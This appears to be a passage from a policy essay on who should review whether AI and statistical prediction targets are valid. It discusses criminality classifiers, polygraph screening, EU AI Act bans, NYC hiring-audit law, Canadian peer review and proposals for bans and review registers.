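In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the paper. More than a thousand researchers and other experts signed it within days. The letter argued that arrest and conviction records reflect the decisions of police and courts, and that no system trained on them could identify criminality without reproducing racial bias. It also asked all publishers to reject similar work in future.

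Springer Nature replied that the paper had been submitted to a conference and rejected after peer review. According to the publisher, the series editor made the decision on June 16 and told the authors on June 22, about when the letter appeared. Public protest clearly led the university to withdraw its announcement, but peer review may have stopped the paper. The reviewers' reasons are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they objected to the target, the data or something else.

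Protest is an unreliable form of review. It worked here because the university advertised a shocking claim before publication. Critics are less likely to notice a paper with a dull title or a product that a vendor sells privately to police. Many signatures also do not show that an objection is correct, and protest could stop sound research on an unpopular subject.

Many researchers skip these checks. Wu and Zhang posted their criminality paper on a public server that does not require peer review, and newspapers still reported on it. Companies can also develop and sell a product without a journal's approval.

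### Why ethics committees rarely ask about the target

An ethics committee probably would not have stopped Hashemi and Hall, although the retraction might suggest otherwise. American research ethics committees, known as institutional review boards, exist mainly to protect research participants. They check risks, consent and privacy protections. A study of mugshots from a government research collection may need little or no review, since federal rules exempt much research on publicly available data.

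Under the same rules, a committee weighing a study's risks should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. The people most at risk from a criminality classifier are those whom police would later scan, and they did not take part in the study. Stanford's review board approved Wang and Kosinski's work on sexual orientation, and critics still disputed what the classifier detected.

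Committees have one ground for asking about validity, because a study that cannot answer its question exposes participants to risk for no benefit. But if the photographs already exist and the risk to the people in them looks small, a committee may think the journal should judge whether the design is weak. The journal's reviewers may assume that the committee has already examined an approved study carefully.

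*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) proposes a way to close this gap in health research. It argues that oversight concentrates on privacy, consent, bias and fairness, all of which presuppose that the data represent what researchers claim. It defines "representational veracity" as the extent to which data still truthfully represent people and phenomena at the time of use, which may be years after collection.

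They would have reviewers examine the whole chain from the original problem to the proposed use. One of their ten prompts is to check whether a negative label might mean that no test was done, a problem similar to that of the depression model trained only on diagnosed cases. Another is to check whether the paper's strongest claim goes beyond what the weakest link in the chain can support.

The review also covers where the data came from, whether people's permission extends to the new use, and whether affected communities can object to it. These are important but separate from construct validity, since a community could consent to a study with a useless target. A committee that made one overall judgement might overlook a bad label because the consent procedures were good, so Adebamowo and colleagues insist that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

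Full review would apply only to studies that make claims about subgroups, equity, use in new populations, public health or clinical practice. Other studies would get only the prompt about the strongest claim. That prompt alone could catch a criminality classifier presented as a purely technical exercise, because the labels record arrests and the claim is about character. But a reviewer would have to notice the difference, and the proposal acknowledges that many committees lack the necessary expertise.

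After a bad answer, a committee would refuse a proposed use only if no restriction could make it fit the data. If the data supported a narrower claim, the researchers would have to restrict the claim. If better documentation could settle the doubt, the committee would delay approval until the researchers provided it. For example, genetic risk scores developed mainly from people of European ancestry are, on average, several times more accurate for Europeans than for Africans. Researchers could publish such a score with an honest description, but they could not offer it as a clinical tool for a population in which nobody had shown that it worked.

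Ordinary construct validation probably would not have approved the care model that used cost in place of need. The model was presented as identifying need, and Jacobs and Wallach used construct validity to explain why cost was a poor measure of it. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that validation would have approved the model, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. The real advantage of their proposal is that it would put the question of validity to committees that can already refuse a study. They do not report a trial of the prompts they propose, so nobody yet knows whether committees would use them well.

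### The polygraph precedent

The polygraph is a doubtful test that scientists have reviewed thoroughly. An examiner asks questions while the machine records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure, then judges from the recordings whether the person is lying. Like software that infers lies from faces, the test can misclassify fear as deception.

In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence that the polygraph was valid for screening employees. Five years later, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. Workers can sue, and the Labor Department can fine employers. The law also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion about a person's honesty, which might include some AI products.

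The exceptions only partly match the scientific evidence. Under certain conditions, employers may test a worker they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific theft or other loss, and the evidence for polygraphs is stronger in that use than in general screening. But security companies and drug manufacturers may also screen some applicants, and federal, state and local governments are entirely exempt.

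The Department of Energy later asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to evaluate the polygraph for screening staff at its nuclear laboratories. The council's committee published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* in 2003 and found 57 studies good enough for estimating accuracy. The median AUC was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in the few field studies. Among people not trained to beat the test, polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth about specific incidents much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

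The committee warned against applying these results to screening. Asking whether someone has ever mishandled secrets is much vaguer than asking about a single known theft, and honest people may interpret the question differently. The base-rate problem described earlier also applies, because spies are very rare.

To illustrate this, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, slightly above the medians in the research.

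| How examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To avoid most false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first threshold, about one in 200 of the people who failed would be a spy. With the second, most of the spies would keep their jobs and might even gain credibility from passing. The committee concluded that the test was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen employees at federal agencies.

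Defenders of polygraph screening replied that it could still be useful, because some people confess during an examination and others may not apply for a sensitive job if they expect one. The committee accepted that the polygraph might have these effects. But they depend on people believing that the machine works, and a convincing fake with no sensors might have the same effects, so they do not show that the polygraph's recordings can detect lies. Similarly, if job applicants behave more honestly when they know that face-scoring software is being used, that does not show that its scores are valid.

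Government polygraph screening continued after the review. The Department of Energy narrowed its programme in 2006 but kept it, and intelligence agencies still use the polygraph. The 1988 law, by contrast, changed private hiring quickly, although Congress had much less evidence then. A thorough scientific review can therefore have little effect if the agency that uses the test is free to reject its conclusions.

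### Bans in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some predictions. The bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans, all in Article 5(1), concern targets discussed in earlier sections.

Point (d) prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. This would cover a police force that relied only on a face classifier to make such predictions. The ban does not cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when they already have objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime. The word "solely" makes it arguable whether the ban covers systems that combine a doubtful personality score with other information.

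Point (f) prohibits inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Mukundan and colleagues note that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It would not stop an employer from using software that guesses employees' moods from the words in their emails, though other laws might apply.

Point (g) prohibits using biometric data to sort people by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A product based on Kosinski's work on political orientation would fall under this ban. The list does not include conscientiousness or intelligence, so point (g) would not prohibit a personality score computed from a photograph.

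These bans differ in whether they would still make sense if the software were perfectly accurate. The ban on inferring sexual orientation would, because people have a right to keep it private. Point (d) would too, because its rationale in the Act is the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people by what they have done. Neither ban depends on showing that the target is invalid, and a developer cannot avoid either by reporting better results.

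The emotion ban is based only partly on concerns about validity. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, raises serious concerns about the science. It says that emotional expression varies between cultures, situations and even moments in one person's life, and describes the systems as unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise. It also cites discrimination, intrusion and the unequal power between employers and workers or schools and students.

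The scope of the ban shows that validity was not the deciding reason. A scowl is no better evidence of anger in a shop than in an office, yet the Act lets shops use emotion recognition if they meet certain duties. It also regulates AI versions of the polygraph as high-risk, rather than banning them, when police and border authorities use them. These differences would be hard to justify if lawmakers had based the ban on scientific weakness alone.

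A ban based on rights still holds when technology improves, but it protects only the matters it lists. A ban based on validity can cover any target for which there is no good evidence, including traits lawmakers never thought of, but it has to change when the evidence does. If researchers found a reliable sign of some emotion, a validity ban on detecting it would lose its justification, even though an employee might still have good reason to keep the emotion private.

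### Duties short of a ban

The AI Act relies on documentation and testing for most high-risk systems, including hiring software. Article 10(2)(d) comes closest to a validity review, because it requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data measure and represent. A developer who trains a hiring model on supervisors' ratings would have to state the assumption that the ratings represent good work, which an inspector could then challenge.

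But a documented assumption can still be false, and the article does not require convergent or discriminant evidence or define how much support an assumption needs. Developers of hiring software also assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. A national authority can investigate later and order a company to withdraw a system that breaks the rules, but its staff would need enough expertise to recognise that a neatly documented assumption is false.

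The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The bans on crime prediction, emotion inference and biometric sorting already apply.

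In the meantime, European data protection law offers only partial protection. It requires personal data to be accurate and gives people some protection against automated decisions, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that accurate data can still lead to an unjustified conclusion, such as the employer's claim about diligence in the retention case.

In the United States, the standards institute NIST offers more detailed advice but cannot enforce it. In step MEASURE 2.5 of its AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation demonstrates before deployment that a system is valid and reliable. The accompanying playbook distinguishes construct validity from other kinds of validity, discusses proxies for attributes such as honesty and "hireability", and warns about correlations that arise from an unrelated cause. It also recommends that teams consult experts in the field and respond when someone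 uses a system outside the conditions in which they validated it.

NIST's playbook addresses invalid targets more directly than the other AI rules and guidance described here. An organisation that followed it carefully would have trouble defending a criminality classifier. But the playbook is voluntary, so a vendor that expects a bad result can skip it.

### What could still get through

The table compares these systems. "Before use" means before anyone applies a test or model to the people it is meant to judge.

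| System | What triggers it | Evidence required | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines | Unequal selection rates by race, sex or ethnic group | Criterion, content or construct evidence | Usually after use begins | An employer's use of a test, through enforcement or a lawsuit |
| Buros | A commercial test with enough documentation | Technical data on reliability and validity | After publication | Nothing directly |
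| COTAN | A test chosen or submitted for rating | Evidence on seven criteria | Usually after publication | Nothing directly |
| Journal peer review | A submitted paper | Whatever editors and reviewers request | After the study | Publication in that journal |
| Research ethics committee | Research on people that is not exempt | Consent, privacy and acceptable risk | Before the study | The study |
| US polygraph law | A private employer's request for a lie detector test | None for most uses, which are illegal | Before use | Most private testing |
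| EU bans | A prohibited use | None, apart from proof that an exception applies | Before use | Sale and use |
| EU high-risk duties | A listed use, such as hiring | Documented assumptions, data checks and testing | Before use, from December 2027 | Sale and use |
| NIST MEASURE 2.5 | An organisation's own decision | A demonstration of validity and reliability | Before use | Nothing directly |

Suppose an American company sells employers a conscientiousness score computed from applicants' photographs. It adjusts the score so that men and women pass at equal rates, as do all ethnic groups. The score then has no adverse impact, so the Guidelines do not require employers to validate it. A city or state may require a bias audit, but these audits usually compare selection rates, which the company has already equalised.

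The company developed the product privately and published no paper, so it didn't need peer review and probably didn't need an ethics committee's approval. It has not given Buros any technical data. The polygraph law might apply if the company claimed to detect dishonesty, but it can avoid that by using the word "conscientiousness" instead. It can also ignore NIST's advice.

From December 2027, the company would have to document its assumption that photographs measure conscientiousness if it sold the same product in Europe. It would assess its own compliance. Until then, a rejected applicant in either place could have received a low score without anyone outside the company checking whether a photograph can show how hard a person works.

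## Who should run the review?

Suppose the company that scores conscientiousness from photographs agreed to a validity review. A colleague of the developers would know the data but might damage their own career by objecting. An outside psychologist would have no stake in the product, but the company could refuse to show them the labels, and they could not stop a sale. A reviewer needs five things:

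- knowledge of both the field and measurement, so that someone reviewing a depression screening tool understands depression and construct validity
- independence from the project's success, including pay, promotion and future contracts
- access to the data, the labels and the rule that produced the labels
- a start early enough for the team to change or drop the target
- power to stop the project, or a direct line to someone who has to act on the finding

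No candidate has all five.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Access | Timing | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Strong on the data, uneven on measurement | None | Full | From the first day | Yes, at its own expense |
| Internal board | Depends on its members | Weak | Full, if staff cooperate | From the proposal | While management supports it |
| Buyer or public agency | Strong on the work, often weak on models | Mixed, since it may want the savings | Depends on the contract | Before purchase or launch | Can refuse to use the system |
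| Outside auditor | Varies | Weak if the client chooses and pays | Depends on client and vendor | Usually after development | None |
| Funder or journal | Strong in its own field | Fairly good | Usually documents only | Funder early, journal late | Over money or publication only |
| Professional body | Strong on measurement | Good | Whatever the publisher submits | Usually after release | None |
| Regulator | Often thin | Good | Can demand it where the law allows | Often after a complaint | Strong |

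Funders could ask about the prediction target earliest because they read proposals before anyone collects data, but companies developing products often don't need grants. There is some evidence of how the other possible reviewers behave.

### Inside the company

Developers see the labels first and can most easily abandon a bad target. But the hospital teams described earlier knew that their labels did not fit their clinical goals and carried on, because they could still get a paper out of the data. A development team should therefore answer the review's questions in writing, and someone outside the team should judge the answers.

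An internal board can run the review if management lets it. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop selling software that inferred emotions from faces. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites concerns about privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and a link between expression and emotion that does not hold across uses, regions and groups. The last two are objections to validity, and the company reached them after consulting internal and external researchers.

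However, the decision came after the product was already on sale. Newshub's *Microsoft stops selling emotion-reading tech, limits face recognition, deep audio fakes* (2022) reports that the company had been examining the science since at least the previous year. In a statement in Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*, the company says its internal standard now helps it assess each system's validity at the start. Outsiders cannot tell how often such a board rejects a system, because they hear only about the cases a company chooses to announce.

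### A trial of third-party review

An outside reviewer is more independent but has to learn about the project from people who may not want to help. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure designed for this situation. The researchers call it assurance to distinguish it from an audit, which usually looks for faults in a finished system. Assurance also covers how people built the system, and it can begin when the project is only an idea.

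The reviewer first identifies the people who lead, design, build, deploy and use the system, and the people it affects. The reviewer then interviews them, using a chart that shows which stages of the project to ask each of them about. After collecting data, code and documents, the reviewer grades each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the result. The reviewer also gives the whole system one of four grades. One of these means that the reviewer did not have enough access to judge, so a company cannot earn a good grade by withholding its data.

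Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. One tagged business documents at a private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four employees at the firm and seven people at the agency, including three who used its system. They also asked six specialists in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions of the procedure.

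Managers at the private firm wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the staff who would use the tool, and a designer said they were "building something that no one was asking for". A few interviews at the start could have saved the cost of building it.

Interview participants also described practical difficulties. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one user found it hard to answer questions about decisions made long before. Staff without technical training struggled with some questions. Several specialists expected reviewers to make mistakes or to judge the same system differently, and one warned that the consequences could be severe. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside review. Participants also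 worried about the time and money a review would take.

The study is weak evidence that this procedure would catch an invalid target. The procedure's designers ran both trials themselves and did not collect either system's data, performance figures or documentation. Interviews can reveal that nobody wanted a tool, but a reviewer usually has to see the labels to know what they record. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory and want long-term studies that compare teams with and without the procedure. Their most useful advice is about when to hold a review. An organisation that can hold only one should probably do so when deciding what the system is for.

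### Auditors paid by their clients

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, already requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an outside bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares results by sex and race but does not have to check what the scores measure. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app inflated everyone's scores equally, it would still pass a bias audit.

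The law still provides evidence of what happens when clients choose their reviewers. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. Independent auditors are supposed to have no financial stake in the outcome, but many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had used another department of their own organisation. Vendors resisted handing over data, and non-disclosure agreements were another obstacle. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows of a client's data that "would give stellar results", though they would never do it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because about half the country's population is.

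In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some auditors had used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not test the tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The tools may have been good, or clients may have chosen not to publish bad results.

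Auditors paid by their clients did not always produce flattering reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's rate was less than four fifths of the comparison group's. But the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool after a bad result, so even an honest auditor can only publish the numbers.

The city's regulator has more power but has used it poorly. The city can fine violators $500 to $1,500 a day. In December 2025, the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers may not have broken the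 law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Applicants who do not know that software scored them cannot complain, so a regulator has to look for violations itself.

### Canada's peer review

Canadian federal departments must arrange a much broader review of software that helps them make administrative decisions about people. The department first fills in a questionnaire, which gives the project an impact level from 1 to 4. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at levels 2 and 3 need review by at least one expert, and those at level 4 need at least two independent reports. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review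 of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* acknowledged that earlier rules neither required publication nor set a time for the review.

Departments choose their own reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns departments against reviewing each other's projects. It recommends allowing one to three months for the review and holding it just before launch, when reviewers can assess the actual system. That timing suits software testing but not questions about the prediction target, because the department has already paid for most of the work by then. Reviewers also have no veto. A senior official considers their report, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

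The Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* contains about 50 questions, many of them on privacy, security, fairness and management. One is whether the proxies and features suit the intended use, and another is whether the labelling methods are appropriate. An expert in measurement could use either question to reject an invalid target, but a reviewer without that training could easily tick both. Lack of expertise has been a problem in Canada before, and officials quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* say that the impact questionnaires improved when legal and subject specialists worked on them with IT staff.

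The Secretariat's own hiring pilot, which planned to use Knockri to score job interviews, illustrates the gap. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* lists cognitive abilities and personality traits among the things Knockri assesses. According to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, staff would compare the scores with human evaluations and check for differences between demographic groups. They would also review every candidate regardless of score, which limits the harm from an inaccurate score. But a candidate's confident manner may raise both the software's scores and the human evaluators' ratings, so ratings from former colleagues would be a more independent check.

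A buyer has two advantages over the other candidates: it knows what decision the score will affect, and it can refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor provides the labels. To use them, a department would need a measurement specialist at the proposal stage and a rule that the project stops if an objection to the target is unresolved.

### The case for a ban

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that lawmakers should prohibit physiognomic AI as a class, without reviewing each system. They define it as software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities, protected status, body composition or future social outcomes from their physical or behavioural characteristics. They want lawmakers to declare such systems unfair and deceptive under consumer law, extend biometric privacy laws to prohibit them, and ban them in public accommodations such as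 hotels, restaurants and theatres. One precedent is an ordinance in Azusa, California, against practising phrenology for a fee.

Stark and Hutson mainly argue that physiognomy is unjust in principle, so no procedure can repair it. If officials graded people's worth by measuring their skulls, having a supervisor check the measurements would not make the practice acceptable. Stark and Hutson also argue that procedural safeguards make the practice look legitimate by changing the question from whether to use such systems to how to use them. Their practical argument is that without a general ban, regulators have to fight every product separately, which favours the developers.

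Critics can object that the definition's boundary is vague. It might cover a typing test that uses AI to judge applicants' speed and accuracy, because the test infers a capability from behaviour. Stark and Hutson expect and accept the complaint that they lump harmless technologies with harmful ones, but reply that many common technologies rest on physiognomic assumptions and deserve scrutiny. That justifies examining those technologies, but not banning all of them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) draws a narrower line, supporting a blanket ban on inferring inner behaviour from outward appearance and strict legal safeguards for software that identifies faces or verifies identity.

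A broad ban could also stop useful medical work. The definition does not mention health, but "body composition" might include the wasting and frailty that probably help the mortality models. Lawmakers could exempt some health uses, as European data protection authorities did when they called for a ban on inferring emotions. Stark and Hutson have less sympathy for assistive technology, and compare the good intentions behind it to those of the phrenologists. Yet a blind person may reasonably want to know whether a friend is smiling. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft was withdrawing certain facial analysis features from general sale but would keep them in tools such as Seeing AI, an app for people with visual impairments.

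Evidence from New York gives some support to the worry that reviews make bad projects respectable. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor who said that an audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not even give the number of applicants in each group. Reviewers can reduce this risk by publishing rejections and by forbidding vendors to advertise more than the finding supports. But every proposal to infer criminality from faces would fail for the same reason, so reviewing each vendor's product separately would waste scarce experts' time.

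### When experts disagree

When experts disagree about what a word such as "extremism" means, rather than about the facts, legislators or another accountable public body should choose the definition openly, after hearing from people the software might flag.

Experts can't settle by vote whether angry people reliably scowl, because that is a question of fact. The psychologists who reviewed the evidence on facial expressions disagreed beforehand but reached a joint conclusion. A reviewer can ask opposing experts to work toward a joint conclusion too, and to say in advance what result would change their minds. If they still disagree, each should publish a separate report, as Canada's reviewers do at level 4.

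The person accountable for the harm, not the developer, should decide how much doubt is acceptable. Doctors might reasonably use a disputed score to recheck low-risk patients, but a court should not use one to jail a defendant. This rule can let a stubborn minority delay a sound project, though requiring objectors to name a test they would accept limits the delay.

### Models that anyone can ask

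A manager can upload two photographs to a chatbot and ask which applicant is more conscientious, without any developer submitting a proposal for that use. One specialist whom Kim and colleagues interviewed thought their procedure was less suited to general-purpose systems. Others suggested adding a role for firms that build on another company's model.

The company that provides the model cannot review every use, but it can test how the model responds to requests to judge character from faces. One test per request is not enough. Datta and colleagues cite research showing that refusals vary with the wording and between repeated attempts, and that models apply them unevenly across demographic groups. If a model refuses such a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Outside testers should repeat each request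 many times and publish how often the model answers.

An employer that uses a chatbot's answers about job applicants should be responsible for reviewing that use. The reviewer would examine the model version, the instructions and the hiring decision together, and a change to any of them could require a new review. An employer that does not want this expense can forbid staff to ask such questions. When someone privately asks a chatbot whether a new acquaintance looks honest, the only safeguard is the model's refusal or warning. Providers also have to avoid refusing so broadly that a blind user cannot get a description of a face.

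### Stopping the search for a laxer reviewer

A developer whose project fails review may take it to another reviewer. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving an unsound project. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a developer who tries five reviewers has a 67% chance of at least one approval. The chance would be lower if most reviewers looked for the same faults, but higher if the developer knew which reviewers were lenient.

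There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports with results for both 2023 and 2024, and almost all used the same auditor in both years. Clients may not need to switch if they can choose an agreeable auditor at the start. They also found that employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the old web address, overwriting the previous one, so the researchers recommend that regulators keep a permanent public collection of audits.

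A register of validity reviews would also have to include failures. Developers would register a project before the review began, and every later reviewer would receive the earlier reports. Each entry should identify the project by its labels, inputs and intended use, since a vendor could otherwise rename "criminality" as "risk" and start again. Honest revisions would still be possible, because a developer who narrowed the claim could point to the change. The register could publish the claim, the finding and the reasons without any code, because companies will object to exposing trade secrets. It could not stop a company from selling the product in a country without such rules, although buyers there could look up the product's entry.

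### Three ways to divide the work

In a buyer-led review, the developer documents the claim and the evidence, and the buyer appoints a panel that includes an expert in the field and a measurement specialist. The buyer must resolve the panel's objections to the target before using the system. This suits public agencies, which often commission a system for one purpose. Small employers rarely have the staff for it, and an agency that has promised savings may choose a lenient panel.

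For a product with many buyers, a regulator could assign the reviewer. Developers would pay a standard fee into a common fund and could not choose their reviewer. The regulator could demand the labels and block a sale, and the developer could appeal. If 50 employers each spent 10 working days reviewing the same hiring tool, they would spend 500 days in total. One central review of 40 days, plus a two-day check by each employer that the findings apply to its own jobs, would take 140. But a central reviewer's mistake would affect all 50 employers, and the regulator would need new legal powers and enough specialists to avoid long queues.

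A third arrangement adds a short list of bans to either of these. Legislators could prohibit decisions about people based on character, criminality or intentions inferred from their faces, with exceptions for medical use and controlled research. Reviewers would then have more time for harder cases, such as the mortality models and the retention forecast. Legislators would have to revisit the list as evidence changed, and courts would have to settle disputes about what it covers, since a vendor might argue that "reliability" is a work skill and not a trait of character. Review would still be needed for invalid targets that do not involve faces, such as using the cost of care to measure need.
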